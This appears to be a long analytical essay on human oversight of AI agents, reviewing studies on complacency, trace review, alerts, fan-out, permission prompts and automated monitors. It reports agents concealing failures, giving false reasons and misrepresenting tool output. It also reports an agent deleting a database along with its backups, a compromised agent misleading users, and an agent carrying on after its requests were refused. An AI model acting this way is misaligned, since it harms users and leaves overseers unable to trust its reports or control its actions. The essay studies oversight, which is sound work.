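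The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its speed does not. In the 1993 experiment, monitoring became poor after about 20 minutes of constant reliability. The engineering students who saw a spacecraft's automated aid fail early were still checking it more closely after 20 correct diagnoses. It would be surprising if a single success erased the effect of a failure in people doing a similar job.

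The 1 of 11 is also too low to fit the theory that the effect of a failure fades. Participants resolved 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and if the effect faded, they should return to about that level.

The simplest explanation is that the group was small. Only six people had a correct task in between, and they supplied all 11 results. At a rate of 39 percent, they would have resolved about four defects, so the anomaly amounts to three defects. The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

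What people learned from the visible failure may also matter. The automatic checks caught it and a comment explained it, so participants could reasonably have concluded that the checks catch the agent's mistakes. Passing checks on the next two tasks would then have reassured them more than they would have before the failure. The spacecraft trainees likewise learned to look for the kind of failure they had seen and not for others.

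Participants learned a different lesson from the results they saw between rounds, because those results revealed mistakes that had passed the checks. In both rounds, they made extra checks in about 91 percent of tasks with a silent defect, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent. They had become better at choosing tests and reading the results.

Every participant saw the results, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine made them suspect a trap. Every round of the experiment had a hidden defect, so that suspicion was sensible, but a developer whose agent has worked well for months has much less reason for it.

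### Reading the trace

A trace might help a reviewer decide where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right figure.

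Participants could read all the agent's steps, but they found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested shorter summaries. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The questions differed between the two formats, so the comparison is rough.

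People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can go to the right website, open the right page and copy the wrong price. A flowchart of its steps would look the same if the price were right.

Some people notice an early mistake but dismiss it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants who reviewed an agent's steps said they had overlooked where an error began because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself later. The drivers on the test track who watched their car approach an obstacle made a similar assumption.

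For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the published averages.

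| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no additional errors with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they no longer rejected two right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people that could be chance. They were also more confident when they were wrong.

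The design may have contributed to the false confidence. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had stated in its trace that it met the requirement, even when it had not. A reviewer who trusted the ticks was therefore trusting a neater version of the agent's own account of its work.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, completing 46 reviews in total. With only the chat window, they correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 7 of 23 reviews. When they could also open a diagram of the steps and the data passed between them, they did so in 15 of 23.

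The diagram helped most when the mistake was visible in it. In one task, the prompt had swapped two groups of news articles, so the agent posted the irrelevant ones to a team's chat channel and filed the relevant ones in a spreadsheet. Five of six people recognised the problem with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent accepted an imaginary place on a CV as a location in Europe. Three of six people recognised this problem with the diagram and two of six without it, since a diagram of where the CV went doesn't show whether the place exists. The flowchart in the earlier study may have been less useful because it mainly showed the order of the agent's actions.

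Every run contained an error, which is a serious limitation. A participant who rejected everything would have got a perfect score, so the diagram may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good work from bad. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included correct answers, which makes their less favourable result easier to interpret.

Reviewers also did better when they compared the agent's output with other evidence, such as the original files or the prompt. They recognised the error in 17 of 23 of these reviews, but in only 1 of 10 where they looked at the output alone. Wu and colleagues did not assign these strategies, and people who compare sources may be better reviewers in other ways. Still, some of these errors were impossible to find from the output alone.

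### An agent that misleads its user

The errors so far were accidental, but an attacker can also tamper with an agent so that it misleads its user. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three realistic tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The participants did not know that the agent was compromised in every task. At the end, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

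Among people who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6 percent noticed something, even counting those who answered "unsure". The figure was 14.1 percent for all participants and 25 percent for those who were interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. Li and colleagues report that 2.7 percent correctly identified what was wrong. They give the size of the single-warning group as 101 in one place and 183 in another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

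These figures aren't comparable with the 39 percent in the programming experiment, because these participants had a job to finish and nobody had asked them to judge whether the agent's work was correct. Many probably failed to look. Only 24 percent of those with the single notice remembered seeing it, and one participant described checking the first few results and trusting the rest. Others may have examined the output and found it convincing. The study doesn't show how many people failed in each way.

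Three-quarters of the participants had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the others. A compromised agent's trace is less useful, because its account of what it did may be misleading too. A reviewer then needs other evidence, such as the original documents.

Li and colleagues emphasize an "expert's paradox", in which technical experts noticed less than other people. With the single notice, the rates were 6.8 percent for experts and 9.6 percent for others, a small difference that could easily be chance. Other studies don't support a general rule. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of silent defects and beginners resolved 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI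 agents made no difference in that experiment. Subject knowledge probably helps when a person uses it to test the work, and helps much less when the work merely looks professional.

### What an alert can fix

An alert can make people look again, but they still have to judge what they see. In the study by Li and colleagues, alerts helped most where the result was easy to check. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6 to 40 percent when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 10 to 50 percent when it searched the web. For travel bookings and email, which took more work to verify, the share rose only from 8 or 9 percent to 15. Alerts also often left people who still missed the problem trusting the agent more.

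The programming experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a reminder to check could help. Participants relied on the required checks alone in only six of the tasks with a silent defect. If a reminder had led them to check further in those six, and they had succeeded as often as people who checked further without a reminder, they would have resolved two or three more defects. If the 23 generic checks had instead tested specific risks, and had succeeded as often as the other tests of specific risks, participants would have resolved about 15 more. The second estimate is probably too high, since people who choose good tests tend to be better programmers, but it is much larger than the first.

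Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could point out which requirements the automatic checks have not tested. They did not try this, but one of their participants noticed unaided that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike. The participant wrote a test for this and found that the code failed.

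## How people supervise agents in daily work, and several at once

Experimenters usually decide how participants supervise an agent, but people at work choose for themselves and change their habits with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the habits of new and experienced users of Claude Code, the agent that Grigorev used.

### Approving less and interrupting more

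People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approval prompts in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that both rates are low, since even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting.

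These figures could be a sign of growing complacency, but Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In its view, their higher interruption rate suggests that they are actively monitoring the agent. This change in supervision could be sensible, because the best supervisor checks less when errors are rare or do little harm.

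The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it seems, because people who turn off permission prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Suppose people interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each action and 21 percent when they don't, these rates stay constant, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If the share of sessions without prompts rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent, even though nobody has become more watchful. A 21-fold difference is probably unrealistic, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

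How often users interrupt per hour also depends on how long turns last. If new users' turns averaged two minutes and experienced users' averaged five, new users would interrupt once in every 40 minutes of the agent's work and experienced users once in every 56. Experienced users would then interrupt a larger share of turns but fewer times per hour.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, and in the same proportions, they interrupt to give context or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns.

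The new and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. Anthropic's curves cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have had little patience for approval prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting. Auto mode has also become the default on several plans since the study, so the same comparison could give quite different results now.

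Anthropic's figures for its own staff give more support to the view that people's trust in agents is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who intervene less because the agent has improved are not complacent. But Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and it could have counted work with an undetected defect as a success.

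To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know which errors users stopped, since careful and careless users can have the same interruption or approval rate. An audit could follow the same users for several months, find the harmful actions in a sample of their sessions, and record whether and how quickly the user intervened. If experience makes people better at choosing when to step in, they should keep catching serious errors while ignoring more trivial ones. If it makes them complacent, they should miss more serious errors, even where those remain common enough to justify checking.

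An experiment on stated choices gives the favourable reading some support. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate a task fully, verify the system's work or reject its help. They reported high trust in 217 of 392 trials but still chose to verify or reject in 172 of those (79 percent), so trust evidently doesn't always lead people to give up control. However, choosing to verify takes much less effort than verifying, and these choices don't show how careful the checks would have been.

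### When the agent asks

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also increased with complexity, but less steeply. Claude again sorted the reasons, this time for 500,000 completed turns.

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
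| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These questions make supervision easier because the user doesn't have to notice that a decision is needed. A question that offers two approaches is also harder to answer by reflex than a permission prompt, because the user can't just say "yes".

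But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10 percent of the time, and sounded so confident that the mistake was hard to spot. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks.

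Software makers also have reasons to reduce interruptions. The coding tool Cursor has an "Auto-review" mode in which a classifier examines some of the agent's actions and blocks about 4 percent of those it examines. It then sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Fewer interruptions leave the user more attention for the remaining cases, but the user may never learn that the agent tried something risky.

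Refusing an agent's requests can have a similar result. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on with the task. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits behind those refusals.

### What developers say they do

Usage records contain little about what people look at while an agent works. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 put most of their effort into oversight before and after the agent's work.

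For a priori control, one developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of instructions that explained the project to it. Others kept the default settings. In co-planning, developers worked out a design with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer learned not to leave an agent alone for long after one made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project.

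The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made this less necessary, since the agent finished quickly and left little to review. Some developers relied instead on signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

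Developers discussed post hoc review more than any other form of supervision. They reviewed more thoroughly when more was at stake, as they should. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one, developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

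Some of their shortcuts are harder to defend. Several developers trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Reviewers are least likely to recognise errors in unfamiliar work, so a sensible supervisor would want more outside evidence there. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and took their agreement as a reason for confidence, but agreement is a useful check only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

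These accounts don't fit easily with Anthropic's description of experienced users who actively monitor their agents. A survey by Salerno and colleagues a year later helps reconcile them. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Fifty-two percent checked the result at the end, 51 percent set limits in advance, and 40 percent let the agent run with little active monitoring. People can interrupt occasionally without watching continuously, for example when they notice a task is taking too long. Developers may also have been giving agents longer tasks by 2026, which would give them more reason to step in.

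Salerno and colleagues' figures on permission requests support both readings of the usage data. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 32 percent were less attentive once an agent had proved reliable. But 77 percent looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70 percent supervised important or risky work more closely. People who skim requests to read files but study requests to delete them are focusing on the requests that matter most.

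Deadlines can override that judgement. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they generated the code without reading it, tested it later and shipped it because it worked. The deadline did not make errors rarer or less harmful. This kind of neglect doesn't require much trust in the agent, so it isn't complacency in the usual sense, and evidence that the agent makes mistakes might not change it.

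Respondents also described their own care inconsistently. Seventy percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully. Thirty-four percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. Some may focus on the parts they consider important, such as a file name, but self-reports can't replace a record of what people catch.

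### Preventing problems or correcting them

The developers' effort before the agent starts may be worthwhile. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer through its screen, with 48 participants using live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

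The supervision strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was built around a plan, but people using these strategies did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

Prevention can still reduce harm considerably. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions and its supervisor stops 40 percent of them, so 12 get through. If a plan halves the problematic actions and the supervisor still stops 40 percent, 6 get through. To do as well without the plan, the supervisor would have to stop 70 percent. The benefit would be smaller if supervisors caught a lower share of problematic actions when these were rarer, as people did with email attacks.

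Chen and colleagues' interviews suggest why correction improved less. People needed controls for intervening, but they also had to recognise when their judgement was needed. A stop button is little help to someone who thinks an action is routine. The study was fairly small for a comparison of four strategies, so it may have missed a modest difference in people's ability to correct the agent. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

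Watching an agent as it works can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites and apps that used dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as by hiding unfavourable terms or choosing a default that costs more. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent. However, even with only one agent to supervise, participants had to divide their attention between its written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other, and several said their focus had narrowed.

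### One person and several agents

Coding tools can now run several agents in parallel. Researchers who study the control of robots have long asked how many machines one person can handle, a number they call *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, whose work *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises, estimated it by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time the person must spend on it. The time a robot can work alone is often called *neglect time*. Counting the robot the person is currently dealing with gives

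fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its supervisor's time. While it works, the supervisor can deal with four other agents for 5 minutes each, so one person can supervise five. But the supervisor also has to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes another 5 minutes, each interaction lasts 10 minutes, and the number falls to three (20/10 + 1).

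Letting robots work alone for longer would often solve this problem, because giving a robot a new destination takes no longer after an hour than after ten minutes. But a coding agent that works twice as long may produce twice as much code to review. The table shows what happens if it does.

| Agent works alone | Review and instructions | Regaining context | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 5 |
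| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.7 |

If review takes twice as long, the longer run isn't quite enough for a fourth agent. The supervisor could add agents by reviewing less of each one's work, but then the increase in fan-out comes from weaker supervision.

In practice, most agents work alone for far less than 20 minutes at a time. In Anthropic's usage study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. At that pace, a user could manage two agents only if each response took 45 seconds or less. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes at the peak in January 2026, while a few months earlier the same share lasted more than 25 minutes.

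The formula also leaves the supervisor no spare time, so the schedule for five agents in the first example works only if they finish at evenly spaced times. If working and interaction times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), two or three agents will sometimes need attention at once. A standard queueing calculation shows that an agent then waits about six minutes on average each time it needs attention, although the supervisor is free for about a fifth of the day. The five agents together finish about four times as much work as one. A sixth would increase the total work finished by only about 10 percent and raise the average wait to nine minutes.

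Olsen and Wood found similar diminishing returns in studies where people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They thought the limit depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* reports that some tasks with large swarms of simple robots have no such limit. It also cites experiments by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman in which interface design strongly affected how many robots a person could control.

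Operators of real robots have described lower limits. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions on a test course. One operator said that three robots were easier to watch than four, five or six, because "you literally cannot micromanage too many agents at all". Even three was difficult on a harder course, and one estimate put the limit at four for a half-hour mission. An operator also mentioned leaving safety concerns to other people on the course. A supervisor without that help might manage fewer.

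Software that helps operators choose what to do next can improve their performance. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators who received such recommendations found 20 percent more targets and searched 26 percent more of the area. They believed they could manage an average of 7.5 drones with the advice and 6.8 without it, but people can misjudge how much they can supervise.

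### Knowing which agent needs attention

The fan-out formula assumes that the supervisor knows when an agent needs attention. In the five-agent example, each agent works for 20 minutes, stops and waits, so the supervisor knows where to go next. If one agent instead misunderstands its task after 2 minutes and carries on, it spends the other 18 minutes producing useless or harmful work, and the supervisor gets no signal to intervene.

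The formula can make a worse agent look easier to supervise. If two agents make the same mistakes but only one stops to ask questions, the silent agent has the longer neglect time and therefore the higher fan-out. If an agent never asked for help or reported a problem, its neglect time would be unlimited, and the formula would imply that one person could supervise any number of such agents. Neglect time is useful only if it ends when the agent's work stops being acceptable, and the supervisor may not know when that happens.

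Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give reasons to doubt that supervisors will notice when an agent is failing. They used Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents fail their users, then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures that users rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. One of the most common was an agent continuing to run without making progress. To someone supervising several agents, such an agent may look just like one that is working well.

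These are judgements about described scenarios, so they don't establish how many failures people would miss. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who merely thought it plausible. This is consistent with the spacecraft experiments, in which trainees learned to look for the kind of failure they had already seen. The difference could also arise because people can only report experiencing the failures they noticed.

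A supervisor can check on each agent before it stops, but that also takes time. If the supervisor spends one minute checking each agent at 5, 10 and 15 minutes, each agent needs 8 minutes of attention in a 25-minute cycle, and one person can supervise three agents instead of five. If regaining context at the end of each run takes another 5 minutes, the number falls to two. The checks would limit the time an agent could spend on a mistake to about 5 minutes, if the supervisor recognised the mistake within a minute.

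An alarm could direct a supervisor's attention without regular checks. *CURA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It monitors signs such as the agent's effort, the content of its reasoning and changes on the screen. Its designers used successful runs to set a threshold that would keep false alarms rare. When the alarm sounded, a more capable AI model examined the run. This rescued 23 of 70 failed runs, but the second model examined only 38 runs, so at least 32 of the failures never reached it. The result is also weak evidence of how well a person would do, since a person would first have to work out what the agent had been doing.

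Even a good alarm doesn't show a supervisor how to divide attention among several agents that need it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as the central problem of supervising many agents, because each interruption uses up attention and each unreviewed action carries a risk. Fan-out counts every agent equally, but an agent changing a production database deserves more attention than one correcting spelling in a manual. To divide attention this way, the supervisor has to know what each agent is doing. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said this was already impossible with sub-agents, which an agent starts to do parts of its task in parallel: "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

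## Where agents differ from autopilots and control rooms

### Stopping and undoing

A supervisor who can't follow what a group of sub-agents is doing can still stop them, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in flight. The supervisor can often undo the agents' work too. For example, programmers normally keep code under version control, which stores every saved version, so one command can reverse a bad edit.

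The out-of-the-loop problem matters less when a supervisor can stop the agent. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, and someone who has been watching an agent may be just as slow. Suppose they need 40 minutes to understand a faulty change that they would have understood in 10 if they had written it themselves. If they stop the agent first, the delay may do no harm beyond the lost half hour. It does more harm when the damage keeps growing after the agent stops, for example when the agent has set the wrong prices in an online shop and orders are still arriving.

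Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may leak sensitive information, make unauthorised payments or publish private data. Only a check beforehand can prevent such harm. If one command in 100 has permanent effects, an agent that issues 200 commands a day will issue two of them. A supervisor has time to study both, provided the software can identify them.

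Undoing an error also depends on noticing it in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't restore a file that an agent deleted 40 days ago. The agent may also destroy the means of recovery, as Grigorev's did when it deleted his automatic backups along with the database.

### Checking the record later

An agent's trace remains after the event, unlike a double jump on Mackworth's clock, so a reviewer can read it the next morning, in short sessions, or in part. The vigilance decrement is therefore less of a problem for someone who reviews traces than for someone who watches a live display.

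Reading a random sample of an agent's steps usually reveals common kinds of error but often misses rare ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen steps and recognises every error among them. If one step in 100 is wrong, the reviewer has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 26 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take about 3,000 steps, or 15 days of the agent's work. A company can use sampling to estimate roughly how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but will probably miss a single disastrous command. A better plan is to read every step with permanent effects and sample the rest.

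Any such plan depends on the trace being complete and truthful. The commands in a trace are usually more dependable than the explanations, because ordinary software records the commands while the language model writes the explanations. But a list of commands can leave out important details, such as what a program did after the agent started it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are spread across components that can change or disappear, so a reviewer may not be able to tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan.

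They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, gave false reasons for their actions, and misrepresented the output of their tools. As a remedy, they propose comparing an agent's summary with the raw log. This can expose a false claim that the agent ran a test, but not a false reason for running it, because the log contains no independent record of reasons.

Even an accurate trace can be hard to use. Grigorev, for example, overlooked the step that replaced his state file. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could find decisions like this that a user should verify. They took 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and gave eight models only the record from before the objection. In one case, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

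None of the models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these sessions, even when the researchers reorganised the trace to make the evidence easier to find. The evidence was often scattered across messages, tool results and files. The scores are for models, so people might do better or worse. The test may also leave out the hardest cases, because it includes only decisions that a user eventually noticed.

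### Uneven and changing reliability

An autopilot does a narrow job in much the same way every day, while agents do many jobs, some far better than others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this a "jagged" profile. Agents do best in software, where a program can test the result and people find errors quickly. They struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and in long-range planning, where early errors compound. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the result.

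Agents' reliability also changes over time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Its results, which Reid and colleagues reproduce, cover mostly programming tasks and show that their length has grown rapidly since late 2024. A new model that is better on average isn't necessarily better at every task, so users can't assume it is safer for their particular work.

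This variation should weaken complacency, as changing reliability did in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, but users may not notice it. The experiment's participants saw failures repeatedly within a session, while an agent's user may see too few to detect even a large change in reliability.

Suppose a new model raises an agent's error rate on one kind of task from one in 500 to one in 100, and a developer assigns it 20 such tasks a month. The chance of a month without errors falls from 96 percent to 82 percent. If half of the errors are silent, the chance of a month without a visible error is still 90 percent after the change, so the developer will probably see nothing unusual even though errors have become five times as frequent.

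A study of radiologists suggests that people can keep following advice after its quality drops. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

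| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system was now wrong nearly a third of the time, so radiologists who had realised this would have had good reason to check its suggestions. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of the cases wrong when the system was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much the first ten correct suggestions contributed to these mistakes. But the International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour.

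Users of agents hear about new models through company announcements, but these usually advertise improvements, so they may lead people to check less. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so an agent's tone is also a poor guide to its reliability. The 1993 result therefore gives users little protection unless they see the failures or someone tells them where the agent is weak.

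### Programs that watch agents

Control room alarms normally check for conditions that an engineer specified beforehand, whereas a language model can read an agent's commands and check them against the user's instructions. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, which shows that this can work far better than asking people. A program can also read every step without getting bored.

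*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the standard calculation for the benefit of adding human inspectors. If each inspector finds 70 percent of defects and their misses are independent, two find 91 percent between them and three find 97.3 percent. But if they all find the same 70 percent, the second and third add nothing.

Programs may share blind spots, for example because two models learned from similar data or because one checker accepts what another has reported. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, provide evidence on the second possibility. They gave language models pairs of functions (short pieces of code), one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They also gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were deliberately false,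 with either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. This difference matters when one program monitors another, because a report that everything is fine gives the monitor no particular place to look.

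Instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao had more success with a separate step that checked each note against the code and flagged the false ones for the model. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points in a test on 300 new pairs. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tools produce such assurances. It also doesn't test whether two models that examine the code separately make the same mistakes.

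People may also relax when they know a machine has already checked the work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot had supposedly already marked and corrected its mistakes. The robot made no mistakes in the first three-quarters of the session, but missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working behind the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

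The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who checked boards after the robot kept up the physical search but paid less attention to what they saw, as some students had in the spacecraft experiments.

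The prevalence effect could also explain the result. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, whereas those checking boards after the robot had only the five it missed, none of which appeared in the first 240 boards. They may have missed more of them because unmarked defects were so rare. The statistical evidence is also modest. The difference was significant in the one-sided test that Cymek and colleagues' prediction allowed, but would have narrowly missed significance in a two-sided test.

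The robot was still useful despite the loss of attention. The table combines the results, assuming that students left the robot's correct marks in place.

| Who inspected the boards | Average defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| One student alone | About 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a student | 1.7 |
| The robot, then a student as accurate as those working alone | 0.8 |

A student and a robot together missed less than a tenth as many defects as a student alone, but about twice as many as a manager would have predicted from the student's solo performance. This strengthens Bainbridge's argument that an alarm reduces missed faults but leaves the operator less likely to catch those the alarm doesn't detect.

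Hiding the first result may preserve the second inspector's effort. In the first of Cymek's 2024 experiments, pairs who inspected images one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, showed no loss of effort compared with people working alone. In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first ones' marks and spent significantly less time searching. Despite the shorter search, they found about as many targets as the first inspectors, with fewer false alarms. Both kinds of team found more targets than one person working alone.

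In earlier research, some teams did no better than a single person. Cymek describes a study in which people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time as a partner. They cut back their checks so much that the pair checked no more of the automated decisions than one person working alone.

A company could hide a classifier's verdict in the same way until users have judged the command themselves. But users would then have to read every command, including the harmless ones the classifier could have approved, and would be back to answering dozens of prompts.

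### Supervisors without training or shifts

Airlines select and train their pilots, airports test their screeners, and Uber limited its test drivers' hours after the Tempe crash. By contrast, anyone with a subscription can start a coding agent late in the evening and supervise it until morning. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now bear almost all the responsibility for oversight but largely lack the tools to do it well.

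Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. They also want companies to ensure that the person overseeing an agent isn't the one who benefits when its work is approved. These measures are sensible for an employer with enough staff, but a freelancer working alone has nobody to hand over to and benefits personally from every task the agent finishes.

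The lack of training makes the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues more relevant to agents. In that experiment, a warning alone prepared students far less well for the first missed alarm than seeing such failures in training. Most people who start using an agent probably get a warning at best. They may first encounter a particular failure in real work, where it can do damage.

### What Article 14 requires

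Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets some requirements for overseers of "high-risk" systems. This category covers safety components of certain products and uses in sensitive areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and asylum. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that moves a website to a new server, as Grigorev's did, probably would not be.

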